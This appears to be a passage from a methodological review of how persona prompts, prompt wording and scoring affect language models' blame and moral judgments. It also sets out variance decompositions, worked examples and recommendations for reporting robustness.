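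| Persona | Cause: agreement | Cause: AUC | Permissibility: agreement | Permissibility: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 0.67 | 32.3% | 0.67 |
| Average over 25 | 39.7% | 0.60 | 28.9% | 0.55 |
| Highest agreement | 42.7% | 0.60 | 37.1% | 0.58 |
| Lowest agreement | 37.2% | 0.62 | 18.5% | 0.58 |

Agreement with people's permissibility judgments was highest with the persona "Allen Lee is a really cool guy" and lowest with "Paul Brown is an anti-vaccine activist". The gap was 18.6 points, compared with 5.5 for causal judgments. Nie and colleagues conclude that causal judgments do not vary much between personas.

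As in the prompt search, however, agreement can rise simply because a model answers "yes" more often, and this matters much more for permissibility than for cause. On cause, people answered "yes" on 48 stories and "no" on 50, so switching from "no" on every story to "yes" on every story would change agreement by only 1.4 points. On permissibility, people answered "yes" on 23 stories and "no" on 10, so the same switch would raise agreement by 21 points, from 16.1% to 37.1%.

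The "cool guy" persona had the highest agreement on permissibility, at exactly 37.1%. The model may not have answered "yes" every time, but it was no better at telling accepted acts from rejected ones than under the worst persona, since its AUC was 0.58 under both. This suggests that the personas mainly changed how readily the model said yes. A similar shift on the causal stories would barely change the agreement score.

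Causal answers may still have been steadier, since a political description, like the word "consequentialist" in the prompt search, bears more directly on permissibility. With 62 moral stories and 144 causal ones, chance differences between personas are about 1.5 times as large for the moral stories, well below the ratio of 3.4 between the two gaps. A flip rate for each task would show whether causal answers were steadier.

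The two tasks also used different models, which complicates the comparison. An appendix reports both models on both tasks, with gaps of 5.2 and 5.5 points on cause and 18.6 points for each model on permissibility. However, the two models' persona scores are nearly identical on almost every measure, even though the models were 12 points apart on permissibility without a persona. One set of persona results may be a copy of the other, in which case the appendix has persona results for only one model and can't rule out the choice of model as the explanation for the difference between tasks.

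### Variation within and between personas

Costa and colleagues separated how much a model's answers vary when nothing changes from how much they vary between personas. A best-to-worst gap combines the two. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 scored questions cover five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is right or wrong, and half ask for agreement with a moral statement. All use a scale from 0 to 5.

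Each of 15 models answered every question ten times under each of 100 personas, or 30,000 requests per model. The temperature was 0.1, each question came in a separate request, and the rating came before the reasoning. For persona p and question q, let μ(p,q) be the mean of the ten ratings and σ(p,q) their standard deviation. If σ̄ is the average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions, moral robustness is

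R = 1/σ̄.

For each question, τ(q) is the standard deviation of the 100 persona means μ(p,q). Moral susceptibility is

S = the average of τ(q) over the 30 questions.

If a model answered one question under three personas, with mean ratings of 1, 3 and 5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across the repeated ratings for each persona, R would be 5 and S would be about 1.63. A researcher simulating different people and a company that wants the same moral outlook in every role would both want a high R. The researcher would want S to match the differences between those people, while the company would want it to be low.

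Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 33-fold difference is small in rating points, with average standard deviations of about 0.30 and 0.009. If one rating in ten is a point away from the others, the standard deviation is 0.32. The least robust models varied by roughly that much on a typical question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on about one persona–question pair in 34.

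Model family (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok or Llama) accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. Susceptibility varied far less, from about 0.66 to 1.04 rating points. (The paper names GPT-4o Mini as the least susceptible model in one place and Llama 4 Scout in others.) Family accounted for 54% of that variation, but this result was not significant, and sorting the 15 models into six groups at random would account for about 36% on average. Even in the least robust models, personas changed the ratings more than repetition did.

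Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, which includes fine-tuning, and susceptibility from the earlier training on text. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it, because they didn't compare any model before and after post-training. Models from one company also usually share serving software, which can affect how much results vary between runs. For the five OpenAI models tested at several temperatures, the differences in robustness grew as the temperature fell.

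"Robustness" here means stability when the same prompt is repeated, so it corresponds to the noise floor. A model could score 108 and still give quite different ratings if the persona's description were paraphrased.

The questionnaire is also only indirect evidence about blame. Its items cover what a respondent cares about, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, but describe no accident, agent or excuse. Someone who values authority might blame Billy for ignoring the merry-go-round rule or the operator for failing to enforce it. Persona descriptions may also affect answers about values more directly than verdicts on a story, because describing a character as traditional nearly gives the answers about authority and purity.

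### Blame scores with and without a persona

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate blame in 131 disputes from Scruples, a collection of Reddit conflicts with votes from human annotators. They chose only disputes in which equal numbers of annotators had blamed the narrator and the other side. Each model wrote about 250 words of reasoning, then rated the dispute from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are strongly to blame).

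The system message assigned the model one of 500 personas, each with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The user message then told the model that its judgment should reflect every aspect of that identity. This instruction is strong, so the results may overstate the effect of merely mentioning a persona in a prompt.

GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.86 without a persona, slightly on the side of blaming the narrator. The average was lower in every persona group, meaning that GPT-4o blamed narrators more when it had a persona. Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B blamed narrators less with personas than without. A researcher who tested only one of these models could therefore have concluded that personas make models harsher or more lenient, depending on which model they chose.

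The next table shows further checks, most of which used 100 of the personas. The model judges as an outside observer in the first two rows and has to imagine being one of the people in the dispute in the last two.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Observer, the two options in reverse order | 2.59 | 3.05 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

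Adding personas lowered GPT-4o's average by about 0.14 (from 2.86 to 2.72), and reversing the options lowered it by about another 0.14. In Llama-4-Maverick, the reversal moved the average from leaning against narrators to neutral. The effect was far larger when the models took a side, with averages about 1.5 points apart between narrator and opponent in both models. This may be good role-play, since people in a quarrel also tend to defend themselves, but the study has no human ratings from those two positions.

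Among the persona attributes, ideology and personality had the clearest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most, while social class made no significant difference. The effects of personality and ideology cannot be fully separated, because the description of a highly open person includes "your views are liberal" and the description of a closed person mentions conservative views. The description of low agreeableness also describes the character as immoral.

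Liu and colleagues point out that several of these patterns resemble findings from psychology, such as older people's harsher judgments of accidental harm. But Scruples doesn't record its annotators' age or politics, so nobody can check whether older or more conservative people blamed these narrators more.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ideology mattered much less on the same 131 disputes. The study gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. Political ideology explained 0.2% to 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Chance alone would produce about 0.3% for an attribute with four or five possible values, so in most of these models ideology had almost no detectable effect.

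The two results are compatible. With up to 65,500 ratings per model, Liu and colleagues could detect very small differences, so a statistically significant difference need not be large. Their personas also had fewer other attributes that could dilute the effect of ideology, and Xiao and colleagues tested mostly smaller models. Neither study supports using a model's "conservative" blame ratings in place of ratings from actual conservatives.

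### When the persona belongs to the user

A model can pick up an identity without any instruction to adopt one. For *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) wrote conversations in which the user had one of 20 professions, such as judge, physician or debt collector. The user spent four messages on ordinary professional matters and expressed no moral opinion, then asked in the fifth how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100. They ran each combination of profession and act 30 times on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

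Profession had a statistically significant effect on the ratings of all ten acts in both models. In GPT-4.1-mini, the average ratings from the harshest and most lenient professions differed by 36.8 points for depriving someone of pleasure and 36.2 points for breaking the law. Gemini's largest gap was 21.7 points, for breaking the law. Its ratings for killing averaged 99.5, which left them little room to vary.

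Because the model was giving its own view, these shifts look like instability. But they may arise partly because the question is so bare. "Breaking the law" could suggest parking offences after one conversation and fraud after another. A blame vignette specifies the act, which should leave less for the model to fill in. The study also has no neutral user for comparison, because in pilot tests the models attributed a profession even to a generic user. It can therefore show that the ratings depend on the user's job, but not which job distorts them.

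### Cultures, jurors and survey participants

A persona may also leave a model's existing bias in place. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* rewrote 11,270 Reddit conflicts to vary the genders of the narrator and the other party. Changing the other party from a man to a woman multiplied the odds that a model blamed the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2, depending on the model. In GPT-5 mini, this change flipped 12% of verdicts, about five times as often towards blame as away from it.

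The researchers then repeated the test on 766 conflicts with personas from 19 cultures, each presented as a man, as a woman and with no stated gender. They left out a DeepSeek model because it cleared almost every narrator. In the three remaining models, the effect appeared in all 57 combinations, so none of the personas removed the bias.

In the same test, the models' bias showed no clear relation to how gender-egalitarian the persona's country was. Earlier research on people had found that the tendency to view women more favourably is weaker in more egalitarian societies. That earlier work did not measure blame verdicts, so the mismatch is only suggestive, but it supports the researchers' own warning that a national persona is a coarse proxy for how people in a country reason.

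Ideology seems to matter more in simulated trials. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected 432,000 verdicts from 20 models playing jurors in controversial criminal cases. The juror's ideology strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Jurors were also generally harsher towards defendants from an opposite background and more lenient towards those like themselves. Averaging over all jurors could hide this second effect entirely, because the harshness and leniency can cancel out.

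Verdict severity is closer to punishment than to blame, and a match on one judgment need not extend to another. In workplace scenarios, Wu and Dreher found that models could make human-like moral judgments while attributing different motives to the people involved. The difference in motives matters because people usually blame someone more for malice than for carelessness. According to *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a follow-up that reuses their data, Wu and Dreher simulated 200 respondents per condition, with ages, genders and student status that followed the make-up of the human sample. This matching removes one possible reason for differences between the model's answers and the human ones, but it can't make the model answer as those people would.

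### Names, descriptions and rewording

If a persona is meant to represent a kind of person, different descriptions of that person should produce similar answers. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested this with opinion surveys and self-descriptions. They signalled race and gender with a name ("Ms. Garcia"), an ordinary description ("a Hispanic woman") or labelled categories. They also either told the model who it was, asked it to think of such a person, or presented the identity as answers in an interview. Across five open models, names and the interview format produced less stereotyped self-descriptions and brought survey answers closer to those of the real groups.

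*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that describing a person's values in the prompt gave smaller errors than listing age, gender, education or nationality. Adding nationality to the values made only a modest difference. This may help explain why demographic labels have so little effect in the blame studies, since they don't specify the values that would affect the verdict.

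In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona effect measured with one prompt still holds with another. They changed one attribute at a time, such as tolerance of risk, and measured how much the odds of a given answer changed. Their 57 attributes covered opinions, decisions and social judgments in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they reworded the prompt, predictions from the old pattern of effects, adjusted only for overall strength, were worse than predictions from a newly measured pattern in all six model pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often worsened the predictions less.

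No published blame experiment appears to have compared persona names with full descriptions, or moved an identical persona from the system message to the user message. Placement could matter, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that many blame verdicts changed when ordinary instructions were moved, though their wording also changed somewhat. Until someone runs those comparisons, we can't assume that a persona effect on blame would hold under a different prompt.

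### Averages and human disagreement

Researchers sometimes average over many personas, hoping to reproduce a population's range of opinion. The average can match even when the range does not. In the revolver story, for example, the bullet's mean rating was near the middle of the scale, but the answers formed two separate clusters. The same problem affects the disputes in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, where Liu and colleagues treat the human average of 3 as neutral even though equal numbers of annotators had blamed each side.

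Xiao and colleagues measured the spread as the effective number of answer options in use. If a share p(c) of the personas chooses option c, it is

E = 1/Σ p(c)²,

which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 5 when all five options are equally common. On the blame disputes, Qwen3-4B averaged 1.20, about what results when 91% of personas choose one option and the rest choose another. On 17 of the 131 disputes, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating. People had split evenly on every one of these disputes, although they voted for a side instead of using a five-point scale.

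At the other extreme, CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, averaged 4.27. Random variation between runs also spreads the answers out, so a wide spread doesn't show that the personas behaved like distinct people. Ideology explained only 0.3% of the variation in this model.

Adding more personas is unlikely to help. Xiao and colleagues compared simulated groups with 2,058 people on a personality questionnaire, and going from 50 to 1,100 personas barely brought the simulated groups closer to the human range. Models could also exaggerate differences between personas. In the models that followed their assigned traits most closely, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations on average. Between groups of people, a difference of two is already considered huge. There were no comparable human ratings for the blame disputes.

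The average also depends on which personas the researcher includes. Liu and colleagues sampled their attribute values evenly, so about a third of their personas were non-binary and a sixth lived in France. Weighting the personas to match a real population would correct the mix but not the answers each persona gives. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit when comparing a model's answers with human surveys. Rescaling the model's probabilities largely removed the error from responding too strongly to personas, but it could not fix cases where the model ranked the groups in the wrong order.

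## Measuring and reporting robustness

A researcher who wants blame ratings from a model must choose one wording, scale and layout from many that would work equally well. Most studies then treat that prompt as fixed, but it can also be treated as a sample of one from all the prompts the researcher could reasonably have used, just as the stories are a sample of possible stories. This idea comes from psychological testing, where two versions of a test meant to measure the same thing should give similar results, a property called parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) classes models' sensitivity to answer labels and option order as a failure of parallel-forms reliability.

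### Splitting a rating into its sources

Suppose a model rates blame in several stories, under several prompts, with several runs of each. The rating of story s under prompt p in run r is

Y(s,p,r) = μ + a(s) + b(p) + c(s,p) + e(s,p,r).

The overall mean is μ. The story effect a(s) is how much more or less blame this story receives than the average story. The prompt effect b(p) is a constant shift that the prompt adds to every story's rating. The story-by-prompt effect c(s,p) is any further shift the prompt causes in this particular story's rating, and e(s,p,r) is the random variation between runs. If these effects are independent, their variances sum to the variance of a single rating.

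Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a fuller version of this model that includes terms for temperature and choice of language model. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly splits the variance of right and wrong answers into question difficulty, prompt sensitivity and variation between runs. A simpler version of that split has no separate term for runs, so its estimate of prompt sensitivity is only an upper bound. Any study that runs each prompt once per story has the same problem, because it can't separate c from e.

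Here is a constructed example with three stories, three prompts and two runs of each combination, on a blame scale from 0 to 100:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 26, 30 | 28, 32 | 30, 34 | 30 |
| Story 2 | 38, 42 | 52, 56 | 54, 58 | 50 |
| Story 3 | 62, 66 | 64, 68 | 78, 82 | 70 |
| Average | 44 | 50 | 56 | 50 |

The variance between runs is 8, because the two runs in every pair differ by 4 points.

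The story-by-prompt variance reflects how far each cell differs from what it would be if prompts shifted all stories equally. Prompt A averages 6 points below the overall mean, so Story 2 should average 44 under it. It averages 40, a leftover of −4. Six of the nine cells have leftovers of ±4, and the other three have none. The squared leftovers add up to 96, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives 24. Each cell averages only two runs, so run variation accounts for 8/2 = 4 of this. Subtracting it leaves a story-by-prompt variance of 20.

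The three prompt averages, 44, 50 and 56, have a variance of 36. Each averages six ratings across three stories, so the story-by-prompt effects contribute 20/3 to that variance and the runs contribute 8/6, a total of 8. Subtracting this leaves 28 for the prompts. The story averages have a variance of 400, and subtracting the same 8 leaves 392 for the stories.

These four numbers show what a larger study would achieve. With S stories, P prompts and R runs of each combination, the variance of the estimated overall mean is

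392/S + 28/P + 20/(S × P) + 8/(S × P × R).

Only the last term contains R. The next table shows a study of 50 requests, followed by three ways of allocating 1,250 requests.

| Stories | Prompts | Runs | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 6.03 |
| 50 | 1 | 25 | 6.02 |
| 1,250 | 1 | 1 | 5.32 |
| 50 | 25 | 1 | 3.00 |

Increasing the number of runs from one to 25 barely changes the actual error. But a 95% interval calculated from run variation alone would narrow from about ±0.8 points to ±0.2, while the correct interval for the average over prompts would be about ±12.

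Adding stories has a similar effect if the researcher keeps to one prompt. An interval based on the differences between stories would contain the true mean about 65% of the time with 50 stories, but only 17% with 1,250. The extra stories narrow the interval around that one prompt's average, which may be several points from the average over all prompts. Messing found the same pattern in Chatbot Arena data, where people vote on which of two models' replies is better. Intervals based on one grading model and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time.

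Prompts don't always matter this much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy under Messing's four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. In a test where models graded the safety of replies, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of grading model for 43.8%. In Huang's experiments on moral ratings, by contrast, most of the variation between forms of a question remained after allowing for variation between runs. Messing recommends a pilot study of the actual task, which is the only way to find out how much the prompt matters there.

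The pilot needs more than two or three prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample from a broader set and argues that prompts accounted for little of the variance. It sensibly bases this on the full decomposition, including how prompts interact with models, because three prompts alone would be weak evidence. If prompt effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three prompts runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With ten prompts, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

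### Averaging over question forms

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, an early survey of moral choices, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 1,367 situations, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The researchers presented each situation in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the actions. The models chose what to do and did not assign blame.

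Let p(a|z) be the probability that the model chooses action a under question form z, counting all replies that mean the same thing. The average over forms is

p̄(a) = Σ w(z) p(a|z),

where the weights w(z) add up to 1. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all six forms equally, but they point out that the choice of weights belongs to the analyst and can change the conclusion. A researcher interested in what chatbot users actually hear might give more weight to the way most users ask.

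An average near 50% has two possible explanations, and two further measures tell them apart. With n equally weighted forms, question-form consistency is

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ_z Σ_a p(a|z) log₂[p(a|z)/p̄(a)],

which is 1 if the form makes no difference. The average entropy,

H = −(1/n) Σ_z Σ_a p(a|z) log₂ p(a|z),

measures how undecided the model is within each form. With two actions and logarithms to base 2, both run from 0 to 1. A model that chooses the first action half the time under every form has C = 1 and H = 1. A model that chooses it 90% of the time under three forms and 10% under the other three also averages 50%, but its C and H are both 0.47. It is fairly sure of its answer each time, and the answer depends on how someone asks. Among the models that hesitated over clear cases, Scherrer and colleagues found some that were sensitive to the wording and others that were unsure whatever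 the wording.

Ratings need a different measure. Huang's spread between forms, described earlier, combines b and c for a single dilemma. It is in rating units, so it shows how far a stance might move under another form. The generalizability coefficient instead compares that movement with the differences between stories. For the order of the stories, using one prompt and one run, it is

G = σ²(story) / [σ²(story) + σ²(story × prompt) + σ²(run)].

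In the constructed example, G is 392/420, or 0.93, which is also the expected correlation between ratings under two randomly chosen prompts. The formula omits the prompt variance because a constant shift in the ratings doesn't change their order. If the level of blame matters as well as the order, the prompt variance of 28 is added to the denominator, and the coefficient falls to 0.88.

Huang's coefficient, the share of variance that comes from differences between dilemmas, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across the 23 model configurations. Such coefficients depend heavily on which stories are used. If the constructed example included only contested cases, with a story variance of 40 instead of 392, the same model and prompts would give a G of 0.59. A coefficient calculated from a mix of outrageous and trivial acts is therefore a poor guide to how a model will rank ordinary quarrels.

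### When an average mixes different questions

Averaging makes sense when the forms ask the same thing in different ways. Messing requires the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method to stay the same across prompts. For example, a discarded fifth MMLU prompt lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the length limit cut them off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance attributed to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, nearly all of it due to the missing instruction.

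For moral questions, it is hard to decide which wordings are equivalent. For example, an average over Himmelreich's "Should I?" and "Is it morally permissible?" wordings would describe neither advice nor permissibility. An average over "cause" and "blame" would be even harder to interpret. If people's ratings, like the model's, differ between two wordings, the researcher should report them as separate questions.

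Averaging a model's choices across conditions can also hide differences between those conditions. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. When they averaged each model's choices over six levels of severity and both printed orders, four of the five models appeared to rank the violations consistently, and their rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the model's choices at any single combination of severity and order. Reversing the printed order changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

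Averaging sets of choices can produce a ranking that none of the sets contains. In one set from a constructed example, a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, each 60% of the time, so its preferences form a circle. In a second set, it judges B worse than A 55% of the time, C worse than B 55% of the time, and A worse than C 90% of the time, which forms a circle in the other direction. When the two sets are averaged, A is judged worse than B in 52.5% of choices, B worse than C in 52.5%, and A worse than C in 65%, which gives the ranking A, B, C from worst to least bad.

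Balancing the printed order helps counter position bias, but the balanced average is not necessarily a judgment the model would give in any one conversation. Publishing the result for each form next to the average prevents that misreading.

### How choosing a prompt inflates agreement

Researchers often try several prompts and report the one that agrees best with people, which tends to overstate agreement. Suppose 25 prompts are equally good, and each measured agreement score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the largest of the 25 errors will be 1.97 standard deviations above zero and the smallest 1.97 below, so the top-scoring prompt will look about 8 points better than it is and score about 16 points higher than the lowest-scoring one.

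Messing applies the same calculation to leaderboards, where a company can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. When one model graded 27 versions under one prompt, the expected gain from doing this was 56 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale. Averaging over five prompts and three grading models reduced the gain to 32 points.

Errors in prompts' scores are seldom independent, because researchers normally try all the prompts on the same stories. If many of those stories happen to be easy for the model, every prompt scores well. MoCa tested 25 personas on 144 causal stories, with agreement of about 40%, so the sampling error of each score has a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the errors were independent and all the personas were equally good, the expected gap between the best and worst personas would be about 16 points. The observed gap was 5.5. When errors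 have a correlation of ρ, the expected gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of about 0.88 would give a gap of 5.5 points even if all the personas were equally good.

Testing every prompt on the same stories makes comparisons between prompts more precise, but it doesn't make the best prompt's score reliable. The stories may happen to be easy or hard for all the prompts, and they may happen to suit the best one in particular. Rerunning that prompt on the same stories would repeat both errors. Researchers should instead choose the prompt on one set of stories and report its agreement on another. Variants of one story should stay in the same set, because a prompt that suits one version will probably suit the others.

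Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, shows how much freedom researchers have when they simulate survey participants. The first study used data from 85 people who completed two questionnaires, one on racial preferences and one on the belief that people generally get what they deserve. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt and the number of questions per request. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real participants but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations.

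Cummins then repeatedly split the human data in half and tested whether the second half or each simulation came closer to the correlation in the first half. On average, 45.4% of the simulations came closer than the second half did, but at least one did so in 99.7% of the splits. A researcher who could choose a simulation after seeing the results could therefore nearly always have reported that a model predicts people better than other people do. A second study reanalysed a well-known paper on simulated voters' attitudes and found that 66 alternative set-ups gave correlations with the human pattern from 0.23 to 0.84. These set-ups differed in more than wording, so the ranges are not estimates of prompt sensitivity alone.

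### What a study should report

Based on the trolley replication, Himmelreich recommends using several prompts, collecting data on several dates, recording the identifier of the system that served each reply, analysing the replies that give no answer, and keeping safety refusals separate from moral judgments. These recommendations apply equally to blame and causation, but a study that compares models with people needs some further ones.

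Researchers should first report the full text of every prompt, including those they tried and dropped, along with the system message, the answer labels and their order, and the rule for turning a reply into a rating. Without the dropped prompts, readers can't tell how much selection went into the result. Researchers should also say which prompts are paraphrases and which ask something different.

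Studies should report agreement with people separately for each prompt, along with the median and the range. They should also state the number of prompts, because the range tends to widen as prompts are added. If the prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the expected range grows from 2.3 standard deviations with five prompts to 3.9 with 25. Studies should use several measures of agreement because a prompt can preserve the order of the stories while shifting every rating, as in the five-story example. Cummins found that set-ups that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. Those that ranked individual people better even tended to have slightly larger errors in the correlation between the two questionnaires.

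Researchers should report flip rates alongside a noise floor calculated the same way. If the flip rate compares one run of the original prompt with one run of the altered prompt, the noise floor should compare two runs of the original. They should also report a separate flip rate for each kind of change, because a single robustness score would hide differences like the one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, where the verdict on 37.9% of dilemmas stayed the same through the surface edits but changed when the point of view changed.

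Researchers should count refusals and unreadable replies for every prompt and setting, because they are rarely spread evenly. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of 480 requests to rate the two dilemmas about a vet when it had no thinking budget, and none of them when it had one. At that model's maximum reasoning setting, the program could read fewer answers on dilemmas where the model's stance was close to neutral. Dropping the unreadable answers would have removed many of the close calls, where a change of wording is most likely to matter.

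Human answers also contain error, which limits how closely a model can agree with them. If two groups of participants would produce average ratings that correlate at r, a model that matched the true averages perfectly should correlate with the measured ones at only about √r. For an r of 0.81 the ceiling is 0.90, so a model at 0.85 is only 0.05 below the maximum. Verdicts are also affected. MoCa had 25 people judge each story, so a story with 65% "yes" answers has a standard error of nearly 10 points, and another 25 people could easily have moved it into the "ambiguous" class. Splitting the human sample in half, as Cummins did, lets researchers compare a model's error directly with that of a second group of people. In that study, the typical error in the correlation between the questionnaires was 0.24 for the second group and 0.26 for the simulations.

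Researchers should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole stories, keeping each story's prompts and runs together, because even a million requests about 18 dilemmas cover only 18 dilemmas. If the claim is about prompts in general, they need to resample the prompts as well.

A full record also includes the model's exact version and settings, the test dates and the backend identifier. OpenAI's identifier, the system fingerprint, can reveal a change in the serving system when the model's name stays the same. Stability over time varies a good deal. When Huang repeated identical prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. But in Himmelreich's study, GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers halved in nine days. Sending the different prompts in random order on each date keeps such a change from being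 mistaken for an effect of the wording.

A model's ratings can also be too stable. Cummins describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which small edits changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People adjusted their ratings, but the models' ratings barely changed. A robustness test should therefore include both edits that should change the ratings, such as having an older boy shove Billy onto the merry-go-round horse, and edits that should not.

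This is close to the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, which Wasson and colleagues take from a 2026 proposal in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues for evaluating moral competence. Performance means giving appropriate answers, and competence means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that blames Billy equally under 25 paraphrases may be responding to his lack of permission or to the words "climbs on anyway". Only changing the facts can help to separate these explanations, and even if the ratings changed correctly every time, that would not prove competence.

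### Is prompt sensitivity overstated?

Some reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They compared the usual automatic scoring, which matches answers by fixed rules or compares the probabilities of the answer options, with a second model that read each reply and decided whether it meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as reader the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives a range of 17 points for the same results, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a slip for 1.7.)

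The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Using a language model to read the answers is not essential, since careful rules for comparing mathematical expressions gave equally stable results on a mathematics benchmark.

However, a model's accuracy can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people check replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the replies to the 12 templates were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was only 52%. For blame, the individual verdict is often what matters. Blame questions also have no answer key, so a reader can check what a reply says but not whether it is right.

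In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) removed much of the scoring problem by converting all answers to common labels, and ran their models at temperature 0. They measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produce a question's most common answer. Consistency averaged 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on questions about values and opinions. Across both kinds of question, paraphrasing had little effect, with an average consistency of 0.913, but changing the order of the options reduced the average to 0.407.

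The figure for option order may be unreliable. The description of the scoring explains how replacement labels were matched to the originals, but for opinion questions it does not mention matching shuffled options. If the scoring kept each letter's old meaning after a shuffle, it would count an unchanged opinion as a change. Without option order, the averages are 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for opinions, so opinions are still somewhat less stable. Better scoring would probably lower some published flip rates for moral questions, particularly in older models that often ignored the answer format. But scoring errors can't explain cases such as Sonnet 4.5's readable "no" to both "approve" and "oppose".

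The other objection is that not every study needs many prompts. A company may build a tool that always uses the same instructions to assess workplace complaints. That prompt is then part of the tool, and its effects on the ratings are part of the behaviour under test. Messing similarly treats the model and temperature as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. In the constructed example, fixing the prompt removes the prompt variance of 28 and lowers the standard error with 50 stories from 6.0 to 2.9 points. More stories will then reduce it further.

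Users of such a tool will still describe their conflicts in their own words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* raises the concern that verdicts may depend on how well someone presents a case rather than on what happened. A test of the tool should therefore keep its instructions fixed and vary the users' accounts. The results would apply only to the model with those instructions, so a company that changed the instructions would have to repeat the test.
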